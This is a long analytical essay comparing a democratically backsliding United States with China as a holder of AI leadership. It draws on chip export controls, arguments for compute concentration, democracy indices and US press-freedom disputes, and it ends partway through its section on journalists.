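# Whether a democratically backsliding United States remains preferable to Chinese AI leadership

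## What is being compared, and why does the answer matter for AI?

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on scarce computer chips. Companies in the United States and a few allied countries design and make nearly all of the best ones, and since 2022 the American government has restricted what China can buy. Defenders of the restrictions give both military and political reasons. The United States is a liberal democracy, with competitive elections and with courts, a legislature and a press that can check the executive. China is a party-state, in which the Chinese Communist Party controls the government, courts, army and media. The defenders argue that if AI is about to confer great power, it is safer in a democracy.

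That defence depends on the United States being a democracy, which has become less certain. Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, rights and checks on the executive by an elected government. Indices that score democracies show it in the United States, though they differ on its extent. This raises the question of whether a backsliding United States remains preferable to China as the leader in AI. AI leadership means having the most capable AI systems, and the computing power to run them at scale, by a margin that matters for power. Governments are already deciding where AI chips may go, and some of those decisions will be hard to undo.

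### Frontier compute and export controls

"Compute" means computing power, and frontier compute means the advanced chips and data centres needed to train and run the most capable AI models. Training a model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, and every later use of the model takes more compute. A country short of chips might therefore train a good model and still be unable to offer it to its whole economy or army.

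The United States and China together hold about 90% of the world's computing power, according to a Center for a New American Security index used in Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). The American share is much larger. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as its American rival Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Spending is also lopsided. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026).

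An export control requires sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the Commerce Department, writes the rules for chips. It first imposed broad limits on the sale of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and policy has since both tightened and loosened. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement. It covered chips and also the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains. The requirement was never enforced. In January 2026 the Trump administration eased the controls on China. Applications to sell chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 there had faced a presumption of denial. Under a rule in the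 Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, officials were instead to judge them case by case if they met certain conditions.

Ten months later the same administration tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been renting time on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which was legal because the existing rules covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The rule the Bureau announced on 16 November 2026 requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China or about twenty other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because the Bureau considers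 chips sent there more likely to be diverted.

Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia row* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. Smuggled chips would add to that. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive days before the rule appeared, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

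The goal behind most of these controls is compute concentration, that is, keeping most frontier compute inside one country or a few allied ones.

### Why the holder of most compute may gain unusual power

A lead in cars or medicines makes a country richer. One reason to expect more from a lead in AI is that a capable model does skilled work in many fields. A country with more chips therefore has something like a larger skilled workforce, which it can move to whatever task it likes. Anthropic reports that access to Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026, allowed the makers of the Firefox browser to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Attackers can use the same skill. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of a tool that finds software weaknesses and chains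 them together.

A lead in AI may also reinforce itself. Researchers with more chips can run more experiments and so find better methods, and AI models now do a growing part of that research. On this view, rivals find it harder each year to close the gap.

A country that leads in AI can also deny others access to it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning and, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, had no contractual remedy. They conclude that access to frontier AI is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days. This is the most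 concrete evidence that compute confers power over others, because it does not depend on forecasts about future machines. It is evidence of how the United States has used that power, not China.

### The argument for compute concentration

Few advocates set out their reasoning step by step, but most versions of it come to this:

1. Advanced AI will give decisive power to whoever leads in it.
2. Some country will lead.
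3. The only realistic leaders are the United States and China.
4. The United States is a liberal democracy and will remain one.
5. Frontier compute should therefore stay in the United States and with its allies.

The argument also depends on two beliefs that advocates tend not to state. The first is that compute largely determines who leads in AI, and the second is that great power is safer with liberal democracies than with party-states.

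Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that even a short lead in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could be militarily decisive. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, compares such a lead to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's technology was twenty to thirty years ahead of Iraq's, and it destroyed Iraq's army in a hundred-hour ground campaign, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would matter as much as the coalition's did. He thought it would probably be enough to disable an enemy's nuclear weapons. He therefore wanted an American-led alliance to have "a healthy lead" of perhaps two years,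 so that it could then offer China a settlement.

Anthropic makes the current case more soberly. Its paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington has closed the routes by which Chinese laboratories obtain American chips and has stopped them from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, Washington has done little or has loosened its controls. Chinese models trail by only a few months, China's economy and security services adopt AI faster than their American counterparts do, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries. The paper also cites an outside study in which America has roughly eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector, a figure that holds only if the United States strengthens its restrictions.

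The American lead is now far shorter than 12 to 24 months, and how much tighter controls would extend it depends partly on why it is so short. Anthropic puts the lead at "at least several months", and Chan gives a similar figure. Huawei produces a twenty-fifth of what Nvidia does, yet the gap in models has so far been modest. Anthropic attributes this to evasion (smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation), which implies that enforcement would widen the gap. Chan agrees that evasion matters but gives more weight to real Chinese advances in efficiency, and he warns that the controls have pushed Beijing into building its own chip industry. Chinese-made chips took nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, where Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. If he is right, concentration gains time but gives up some of the leverage it was meant to preserve. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories,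 so it has a commercial interest in the policy it recommends, which is a reason to check its numbers. Chan has no such interest, and he agrees with Anthropic on the direction of the near-term effect.

### Is a decisive lead possible?

The first premise has drawn the most technical dispute. The political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear power could thwart a disarming strike with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it can matter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung 2026) covers both objections and leaves the matter open. Aschenbrenner partly agreed with the sceptics about espionage. He thought American laboratories were so poorly guarded that China would steal the key methods unless security improved very soon.

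Some history supports the sceptics. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) recalls that many of the people who built the atomic bomb expected a lasting American advantage, but the monopoly lasted four years. Drexel, a fellow at the conservative Hudson Institute and no dove on China, considers a sustained breakaway by either side unlikely because Chinese laboratories follow so closely. He adds that even where a technical lead exists, it may not spread the leader's values. American engineers designed the internet to be open, but the Chinese government turned its own part of it into an instrument of censorship.

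However, four years of monopoly is a long time if AI systems are improving AI systems, and Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this are arguably visible already. Anthropic expects a continuing contest in which advantages accumulate, rather than a single decisive moment, and writes that calling the competition a race gives "the false impression that there is a finish line".

The June directive supports the weak form of the premise, that a leader gains considerable leverage over everyone else. The strong form, that a leader could disarm or dominate all rivals, remains a conjecture on which specialists disagree. If no lead can be decisive, a Chinese lead would be less catastrophic than Aschenbrenner feared, and the rest of the world could more easily resist an American government that abused its lead.

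### Who gains from the story of a race

The second and third premises, that somebody will lead and that it must be one of these two, get much of their persuasiveness from the idea that a race is already under way. Critics doubt this idea and ask who benefits from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how it has been used in lobbying. In 2024, when California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of powerful models before release, a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than thirty times and used it to support every request, including looser copyright rules. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan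 Project" for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people can), a claim that one official later concluded was a sales pitch.

The article's account of China is its more important half. The AI+ Initiative, Beijing's main AI plan, focuses on spreading AI through industry and services and does not mention AGI. The state also has not gathered the country's compute into one effort, as a serious attempt to build AGI would require. Chan gave Congress a similar account. Rendall and colleagues therefore warn that American talk of a race could push China into one.

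These criticisms weaken the argument but do not refute it. A claim can be useful to lobbyists and still be true, and the industry is divided. Nvidia and some White House advisers have used the same rivalry to justify selling China more chips, arguing that Chinese AI should depend on American hardware. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also financed research centres that helped to shape the Biden-era controls, so its criticism is not aimed at an opposing camp. China can also be very ambitious about AI without racing to build AGI. Chan compares its drive for self-sufficiency in chips to a Manhattan Project, and its army and security agencies have long wanted AI. China could come to lead through wide adoption without having set out to win a race. But the critics do undermine the claim of urgency, and with it the assumption that concentration and defeat are the only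 alternatives.

Concentrating AI development in an American-only project carries its own risk. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a rival state that cannot catch up with such a project can accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten escalating coercion. Including allies could calm such a rival somewhat, but it would also mean sharing decisions and creating more places from which secrets can leak. The potential calming effect is one reason the argument usually concludes in favor of leadership by the United States "and allies".

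### The premise that backsliding attacks

Even if the advocates are right about everything above, their argument still needs its fourth premise, that the United States is a liberal democracy and will remain one. Of the argument's five steps, this is the only one that backsliding directly undermines, and the one advocates have defended least. Anthropic says that responsibility for powerful AI should rest with "democratically elected governments" and counts the United States among them throughout. It names resilience, a country's ability to keep its politics stable through the economic upheaval, as one of four fronts of the competition, but then sets the subject aside. Aschenbrenner warned that freedom and democracy are not a given, but he was thinking of foreign tyranny.

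Aschenbrenner's reasoning also applies to the United States. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse an order or join a revolt. He feared that robotic forces obedient to one leader would remove that check and make a dictatorship permanent. An elected president who had escaped the courts and the legislature could use such forces just as well, and Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly "could also empower *internal* dictators". The first and fourth premises are therefore linked, because the more decisive the power that AI confers, the more the whole case depends on the character of the government that would hold it.

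The premise contains two claims, that the United States is still a democracy in 2026 and that it will be one when the AI systems that matter are running. The second claim is much harder to support, and it matters because chip plants, data centres and alliances last for decades.

If the premise fails as stated, it does not follow that China should lead, or even that chip controls should end. Advocates of concentration can still argue that a damaged American democracy would hold this power more safely than the party-state would, and most of them would probably be content with that. Supporting this claim takes evidence from both countries about whether the press can still expose the government, whether courts can stop it, and whether anyone can remove the leader. The evidence also has to show how much safer the United States would be, because concentration does harm, including provoking China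 and leaving allies dependent. Only a wide gap between the two countries could justify serious harm.

### Preferable for whom, and over what period

"Preferable" can mean better for the leading country's own citizens, for people everywhere else, or for the long-term future, and the answer can differ among the three.

For citizens, the relevant difference is freedom at home, such as whether a journalist or a judge can defy the government. Comparing the two countries on this basis may help more in deciding where to live than in deciding who should have the AI chips. The party-state already uses AI to censor speech and to watch the Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang, and it could go on doing so with models a year behind the best. An American lead would slow the improvement of those tools but would not take them away.

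For the rest of the world, the leader's conduct abroad is what matters, and its domestic liberty is at best an indirect guide to that conduct. A European hospital that relies on an American or Chinese model depends on decisions by officials its patients cannot vote out. China's sales of surveillance technology to other autocracies count against it, while the sudden withdrawal of models in June counts against the United States.

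The long-term sense concerns whether mistakes can be corrected. Aschenbrenner wrote that he believed in democracy "because I don't know what the right values are". On this view, the main merit of a democracy is that people can change their minds and replace their rulers, and the worst outcome is entrenchment, in which a ruler or group can no longer be removed by any domestic means. A country might have a cruel government for four years and still do well by this measure if that government then leaves power.

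That last possibility requires distinguishing a country's present government from its political system. The Trump administration is a government, while the system consists of the constitution, the courts, the fifty states, the elections and the habits that keep them working. Some people who dislike the administration's conduct sometimes conclude that Washington is no longer any better than Beijing, and some admirers of the constitution sometimes reply as though that conduct did not matter. In backsliding, a government alters the system that is supposed to outlast it, so the two are hard to separate.

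Control over compute rests more with the current government than with the political system. The Commerce Department issued its November rule without advance notice or public comment, using powers Congress granted in 2018 (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The same department issued the June order to Anthropic. The comparison therefore depends heavily on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives by 2028, as Anthropic expects, members of the present administration will hold the American lead, and the system will matter mainly through its ability to restrain them. If it takes until the late 2030s, several elections will have intervened, and the important question will be whether those elections could still change who governs.

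## How far apart do democracy measures put the two countries?

The case for preferring American AI leadership despite the damage to American democracy depends on the United States still being much more democratic than China. Several organisations score countries on democracy every year, and their scores give a first estimate of the gap. The most detailed scores come from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Its main measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of a country's elections with the limits on its executive.

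V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gave the United States 0.57 for 2025, down 24% from 0.75 in 2024, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st among 179. China scored 0.04 and ranked 171st, between Venezuela and Belarus. V-Dem also sorts countries into four types. It moved the United States from liberal democracy to electoral democracy, meaning that elections are still free and fair but the checks on the government between elections are weaker. It classifies China as a closed autocracy, the least democratic type.

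The American score is at its lowest since 1965, and its one-year fall is the largest in a series that starts in 1789. Over Donald Trump's first term the score fell from 0.85 to 0.73, and by 2023 it had recovered only to 0.79. According to Nord and colleagues, Viktor Orbán needed more than four years to lower Hungary's score by as much as the American score fell in one, and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey and Narendra Modi in India needed about ten.

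### How expert answers become a score

V-Dem relies on experts for questions that require judgement, such as whether a legislature would investigate a president who broke the law. More than 4,200 scholars and other specialists answer its questions, mostly on scales from 0 to 4. About three-quarters have a doctorate, and 61% were born or live in the country they mainly rate. Some experts are stricter than others, so V-Dem also has experts rate short descriptions of imaginary countries. A statistical model uses the results to estimate how strict and how reliable each expert is, and takes this into account when combining their answers into a best estimate for each question, with a margin of uncertainty.

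These estimates feed two indices. The Electoral Democracy Index covers the right to vote, the conduct of elections, whether elected officials hold real power, and freedom of association and expression. The Liberal Component Index covers the limits that legislatures and courts place on the executive, together with civil liberties and equality before the law. If E is the electoral index raised to the power 1.585 and L is the liberal component, then:

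Liberal Democracy Index = 0.25 × E + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E × L

The exponent lowers middling electoral scores (0.5 becomes 0.33), and the last term means that a country must do well on both components to score highly. The United States scores 0.74 on the electoral index and 0.75 on the liberal component. Its E is therefore 0.62, and the formula gives 0.575, which matches the published 0.57 within rounding. China scores 0.07 and 0.14, so its E is about 0.015 and nearly all of its overall score of 0.04 comes from the liberal component.

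The rankings are imprecise. The American score has a standard deviation of 0.054, and the countries within that distance of it rank from 42nd to 61st. But the gap between the United States and China is 0.53, almost ten times the combined uncertainty of the two scores.

### What fell and what held

The steepest fall is in the scores for Congress. V-Dem's measure of legislative constraints on the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, its lowest level in over a hundred years. Nord and colleagues call this a loss of one-third, though the drop is 29%. The experts' rating of how likely Congress would be to investigate the executive in practice fell from 3.7 out of 4 in 2023 to 2.3. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters. His administration also cancelled or redirected money that Congress had already assigned.

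The measure for the courts fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84. Freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73, largely because of pressure on the press, and civil rights and equality before the law fell from 0.94 to 0.82. The electoral index fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in a year without a national election because it includes freedom of expression. By the formula above, the declines in the electoral index and the liberal component contributed about equally to the total decline.

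The US scores for elections did not change in 2025, but this is weak evidence that elections are safe. V-Dem's experts answer questions about intimidation, irregularities and fairness only in years when a country holds an election, so the 2025 score carries over their judgment that the 2024 election was free and fair. The November 2026 midterms can affect the index only when V-Dem publishes its scores for 2026.

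If the American electoral index fell to 0.5, roughly where V-Dem draws the line between democracy and autocracy, and nothing else changed, the formula would put the country's Liberal Democracy Index at about 0.40. About half of the 2024 gap with China would remain.

### How much of the gap has closed

Assuming China's score stayed constant, the gap between the two countries on V-Dem's index was about 0.81 in 2015, 0.71 in 2024 and 0.53 in 2025. It shrank by a quarter in the last year and by about a third over the decade. V-Dem's data support the assumption, because the index changed by a statistically significant amount in only four countries between 2024 and 2025, and China is not among those with a strong rise or fall since 2015.

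Hungary scored 0.32 in 2025, almost exactly halfway between the United States and China. India scored 0.26, Turkey 0.11 and Russia 0.06. V-Dem classes all four as electoral autocracies, which hold elections that are not free and fair. Turkey and Russia score close to China on this scale even though they still hold elections.

Other indices record a much smaller change. Freedom House, a research group in Washington, scores countries out of 100, with 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. Outside analysts propose the scores, and expert advisers and staff then agree on them. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gave the United States 81 points for 2025, down from 84, and still rated it Free. No country rated Free lost more points that year. The score is the lowest for the United States since the 100-point scale began in 2002 and puts it level with South Africa,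 according to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026).

The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), the research arm of *The Economist*'s publisher, scores countries from 0 to 10. In its *Democracy Index 2025* (2026), the United States fell 0.2 points to 7.65 and dropped from 28th to 34th place. It is still a "flawed democracy", EIU's category for scores from 6 to 8, as it has been since 2016. EIU credits the courts with limiting the damage and would be surprised if the country fell into the next category down, "hybrid regime".

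China is near the bottom of both scales. For 2024, Freedom House gave it 9 points out of 100 and the EIU about 2.1 out of 10. The table uses those figures for both years. The American figures are from the comparison in Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* (2026).

| Index | US, 2015 | US, 2024 | US, 2025 | China | Share of the 2024 gap closed in 2025 |
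|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democracy Index (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 25% |
| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 90 | 84 | 81 | 9 | 4% |
| EIU (0 to 10) | 8.05 | 7.85 | 7.65 | 2.1 | 3% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how each organisation combines its scores. The EIU's *Democracy Index 2024* (2025) takes a plain average of five categories, in which the United States scored 9.17 for elections, 6.43 for the functioning of government, 8.89 for political participation, 6.25 for political culture and 8.53 for civil liberties. A one-point drop in the functioning of government would therefore lower the total by only 0.2. Participation and political culture make up 40% of the total, and a president who ignores Congress has little effect on either. V-Dem's main index leaves out both and gives far more weight to checks on the executive.

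Those checks matter most in deciding who can be trusted with concentrated power, so V-Dem's measure is the most relevant here. It is also the most sensitive to one set of judgements about one year, and the smaller changes on other measures are a reason not to treat the 25% figure as exact. A fair reading is that the gap remains wide on every scale but has narrowed sharply on the dimension that the argument for concentrating power relies on.

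Some assessments are harsher. The Polity Project, which grades countries from -10 to +10, lowered the United States from +10 in 2015 to +5 in 2020. In January 2025 it wrote that the country "is no longer considered a democracy and lies at the cusp of autocracy". Pew Research Center leaves Polity out of the comparison because the project's funding is irregular and it no longer updates every year. The political scientist Steven Levitsky also calls the present American regime a form of authoritarianism. The Steady State, a group of former national security and intelligence officials, sees the country moving into competitive authoritarianism, in which elections are real but those in power have a large advantage.

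Bright Line Watch, a project that surveys American political scientists, provides quicker ratings but covers mainly the United States. Its experts rated American democracy at 67 out of 100 after the November 2024 election and at 55 in February 2025, within weeks of the inauguration. The drop might reflect how fast the administration moved, or how readily scholars mark down a president whom most of them oppose.

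### Do the experts exaggerate?

Andrew Little and Anne Meng made the best-known case for doubting the expert ratings in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). Most evidence of a worldwide decline came from these ratings, so they looked at countable outcomes, such as how often governments lose elections and by how much they win. These measures showed little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. One possible explanation for the difference is that rulers have turned to subtler methods that the counts miss. Another is that constant news about democratic decline may have led experts to mark down conduct they would once have let pass. Little and Meng argued that the evidence did not justify confidence in global backsliding, though they did not claim to have disproved it.

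A group of V-Dem researchers led by Carl Henrik Knutsen replied the same year. They objected that counts of election results leave out much of what makes a democracy. A government can capture television stations and harass its opponents and still occasionally lose an election. They also checked whether their own experts had grown more pessimistic and reported little sign of it.

The 2025 data give some support to the reply. A general mood of gloom should have lowered scores in many countries, yet 175 of 179 did not change significantly. The experts who rate the United States could still be biased, because they are largely a separate group. Ordinary Americans think better of their democracy when their own party is in power. Pew Research Center found that 38% of Republicans called it a good example for other countries in March 2026, up from 17% in April 2024, while the share among Democrats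 fell from 22% to 12%. Experts may have a similar bias, since American political scientists lean heavily towards the Democrats. But if they were simply venting their dislike of Trump, they would probably have lowered their scores for the courts as much as for Congress, and they did not.

The countable measures do not contradict the American scores for 2025 either. Little and Meng relied largely on elections, and the United States held no national election that year. Other counts, such as the 225 orders and the 49 laws, point in the same direction as the experts' scores, although they cannot show whether Congress was cowed or simply agreed.

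V-Dem's founders have different doubts. In a commentary printed with Nord and colleagues' findings, four of its five principal investigators criticise the "inflated language" about a global collapse and call the cut-offs between types of regime arbitrary. By that argument, the US move from "liberal" to "electoral" democracy made headlines but adds no information beyond the underlying score. But they accept the fall in the US score from 0.75 to 0.57 and call it "the big story" of the year. Their agreement on this point is more credible because they criticise their colleagues in the same commentary.

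If expert bias explained the whole fall in the US score in 2025, the gap between the two countries would be 0.71 instead of 0.53, and the argument for American leadership would be stronger. Expert bias therefore mainly weakens the claim that the two countries have become much alike.

### Is a president with a mandate backsliding?

Supporters of the administration deny that American democracy is eroding. Trump campaigned on much of what he has since done. He won an election that V-Dem's experts rate as free and fair, and voters gave his party both houses of Congress. The Constitution gives the executive power to the president. According to the unitary executive theory, he may therefore direct and dismiss everyone in the executive branch, and an official he cannot dismiss is not accountable to voters. Supporters think a Republican Congress that declines to investigate him is doing what its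 voters want, and that V-Dem's experts mistake its agreement with him for a surrender of its powers.

Nord and colleagues dismiss the theory as "a fringe constitutional doctrine", which understates its legal support. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court used similar reasoning to let presidents fire the head of a consumer protection agency at will. But the mandate argument has trouble explaining the size of the fall. Presidents of both parties have governed with friendly majorities in Congress many times in the past century, and the measure of legislative constraints never sank this low, so party loyalty alone would not explain the drop.

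Some of the conduct also goes beyond what an election can authorise. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, opened 39 investigations into possible violations of the law, according to EIU. Four federal judges ruled that Trump's orders against law firms that had represented his opponents violated the firms' constitutional rights. When the Supreme Court struck down his tariffs, he imposed new ones under a different law. Critics call that evasion, but supporters can fairly answer that a government bound by courts is supposed to use another law in that situation.

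The legal dispute matters less than it seems for the choice between American and Chinese leadership. A president can act lawfully and still face a Congress that will not question him. If AI gives great power to whoever controls it, such a weak check is a danger whether or not voters asked for it.

### Direction and permanence

A country's score for one year does not show which way it is moving. Poland and Italy both scored 0.64 in 2025, but Poland's score has been rising since 2022 while Italy's has been falling. The American score has returned to its level of 1965, when the Voting Rights Act banned racial discrimination in voting and the country was becoming more democratic. Equal scores can also reflect different defects, which may need quite different repairs. In 1965 the worst American defects concerned who could vote and who had civil rights, while today the main weakness is in the limits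 on the president.

A score also doesn't measure how hard a change would be to undo. V-Dem classed Mauritius as an autocracy by 2023, but voters changed the government in 2024 and the country was a democracy again a year later. Zambia regained its democratic status in 2022 and had lost it again by 2025. How often countries recover has to be learned from their histories, not from a single year's score. Two countries could both score 0.57 even if voters in one can still remove the government and the ruler of the other has made sure they cannot, and experts might take years to register the difference.

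China's score has almost no room to fall. If the party tightened its control further, or if one man took over powers that the party leadership used to share, the score could drop by 0.04 at most. Almost any large change in the measured gap must therefore come from a change in the American score or from liberalisation in China, and the scores show no sign of liberalisation there.

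## How free is the press in each country?

Pressure on the press accounts for much of the recent fall in American democracy scores. Press freedom also matters for AI, because a government that misuses AI will probably do so in secret, and courts and voters cannot respond until someone finds out and publishes it.

Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, ranks 180 countries and territories each year on the political, legal, economic, social and security conditions in which journalists work. Its 2026 index put the United States 64th, down from 57th a year earlier and 17th in 2002, according to Democracy Now!'s *Press Freedom Hits New Low, U.S. Drops to 64th in the World*. China is in the bottom three with North Korea and Eritrea, as it has been for years (University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *Reporters without borders*, 2026). RSF's director for North America, Clayton Weimers,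 calls Trump the biggest threat to American press freedom but also blames media mergers, lost journalism jobs and police violence against reporters. The American rank therefore partly reflects a weak news business rather than state control.

Each year on 1 December, the Committee to Protect Journalists, a group in New York, counts the journalists in prison for their work. Its latest count, for 2025, was 330 worldwide, including 50 in China, more than in any other country (Reuters, 2026). Seven of the 50 were in Hong Kong, according to The Tibet Post's *China was the world's worst jailer of journalists in 2025*. American authorities detained Mario Guevara, a Salvadoran journalist, in June 2025 after he covered a protest against Trump, but the count leaves him out because they deported him before 1 December, according to Nova News' *Imprisoned journalists exceed 300 for fifth consecutive year*.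 The count also leaves out pressure that stops short of prison, which is the main kind of pressure on journalists in the United States.

### Licences, lawsuits and owners

The American government licenses television and radio stations, through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), but not newspapers or websites. Brendan Carr, whom Trump made FCC chairman in January 2025, began by reopening three complaints that his predecessor had closed, against CBS, ABC and NBC over their treatment of the 2024 campaign. Carr did not reopen a closed complaint against a Fox station over Fox News's coverage of the 2020 election, according to Barr in *Led by Trump-picked chairman, the FCC takes aim at media companies*.

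In spring 2026 the FCC ordered eight ABC stations to apply early for renewal of their licences, the first of which was not due to expire until 2028. The order came a day after Trump called on ABC to fire the comedian Jimmy Kimmel over a skit. The FCC said it was examining diversity policies at Disney, ABC's owner. A federal judge, Loren AliKhan, found that explanation not credible and blocked the reviews on 25 November, as Laughing Place's *Judge Blocks FCC's Early Review of ABC Station Licenses* reports. She counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences.

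The FCC took no licence from ABC, but its threat to do so changed what viewers saw. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) lists examples from ABC's lawyers. Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, went on YouTube instead of television, and the talk show *The View* stopped inviting candidates in the months before the midterm elections. Talarico won anyway, but the ruling came three weeks after the vote, too late for voters to see the interview on television. AliKhan also declined to forbid other kinds of FCC pressure on ABC's editors. Carr says he will appeal and is moving against broadcasters on "dozens of different fronts" (TV Technology's *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Striking Down ABC License Review*).

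Trump has also sued news companies himself. In 2024 he sued CBS over an interview on its programme *60 Minutes* with Kamala Harris, his opponent in that year's election. Stelter (2025), in *Inside the first day of Paramount's new regime under David Ellison*, calls the suit "legally dubious", but CBS's parent company, Paramount, settled it for $16 million. The settlement became public in July 2025, the same month regulators approved Paramount's merger with Skydance, a film company. Officials denied any connection. ABC had settled a defamation suit by Trump for $15 million in December 2024. *The New York Times*, which he sued for $15 billion in 2025, holds no broadcast licences and had no merger awaiting approval, and it chose to fight the suit. Three cases are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that a newsroom is most vulnerable to such suits when its owner needs something from the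 government.

The merger gave CBS to David Ellison, whose father Larry, the founder of Oracle, is an ally of President Trump. Ellison's new head of CBS News, Bari Weiss, delayed a *60 Minutes* story critical of the administration. She approved it a few weeks later and expressed regret over the controversy (Stelter, *What does the Paramount-WBD merger mean for CNN?*, 2026). In October 2026 Ellison's company bought CNN's owner for $81 billion. Trump had said it was "imperative that CNN be sold", and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Ellison had promised officials "sweeping changes" there (Mediaite, *David Ellison Reportedly Promised Trump 'Sweeping Changes' at CNN*). CNN has kept its editor so far. A settlement with states that challenged the purchase requires the company to create a board to monitor editorial independence, but the company will choose the members (Business Standard, *CNN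 now has new owner*, 2026).

### Access, searches and prosecutions

In February 2025 the White House began barring the Associated Press from the Oval Office and the president's plane because the agency still wrote "Gulf of Mexico" rather than "Gulf of America". An appeals court has allowed this while the case continues (The Spokesman-Review's *Appeals court lets White House exclude Associated Press*). On 18 September 2026 Trump barred CNN, MS NOW and Politico from the White House altogether, citing their "FAKE NEWS". The ban affected 78 journalists (TheWrap's *Trump Admin Appeals Ruling*).

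Timothy Kelly, a federal judge whom Trump appointed, suspended the ban six days later and blocked it for the rest of the case on 13 October. He relied on Trump's public statements that the ban was a response to the outlets' coverage (NPR's *CNN, MS NOW and Politico prevail against White House* (2026)). In early December the outlets were still asking Kelly to restore their access to the Oval Office and Air Force One. He questioned whether it matters to the public which reporters are in such small spaces, since the pictures and accounts still come out (IBTimes UK's *'Severe Retaliation'*). He is right about the pictures, but a president who picks the reporters also influences which questions they ask.

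The Pentagon went further in limiting how reporters gather news. In October 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth introduced rules under which reporters could lose their passes for seeking information from staff not authorised to give it (TheWrap's *Pentagon's Escort Policy for Journalists Temporarily Reinstated By Court*). Nearly the whole press corps, including Fox News, left the building rather than agree to them. After a judge struck down some of the rules in March 2026, the Pentagon moved the press workspace out of the building and required an escort for every reporter. An appeals court let the escort rule stand in July while the case continues, according to CBS News' *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters*. The rule does not restrict publishing, but few officials will confide in a reporter in front of an escort.

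Leak investigations also threaten sources. In April 2025 the Justice Department withdrew a Biden-era policy that had largely barred prosecutors from seizing reporters' records. In January 2026 the FBI searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter. The *New York Times* has reported that the government also subpoenaed its reporters, according to Hindustan Times' *Why is the Justice Department investigating ABC, CBS, CNN, NBC and Fox*.

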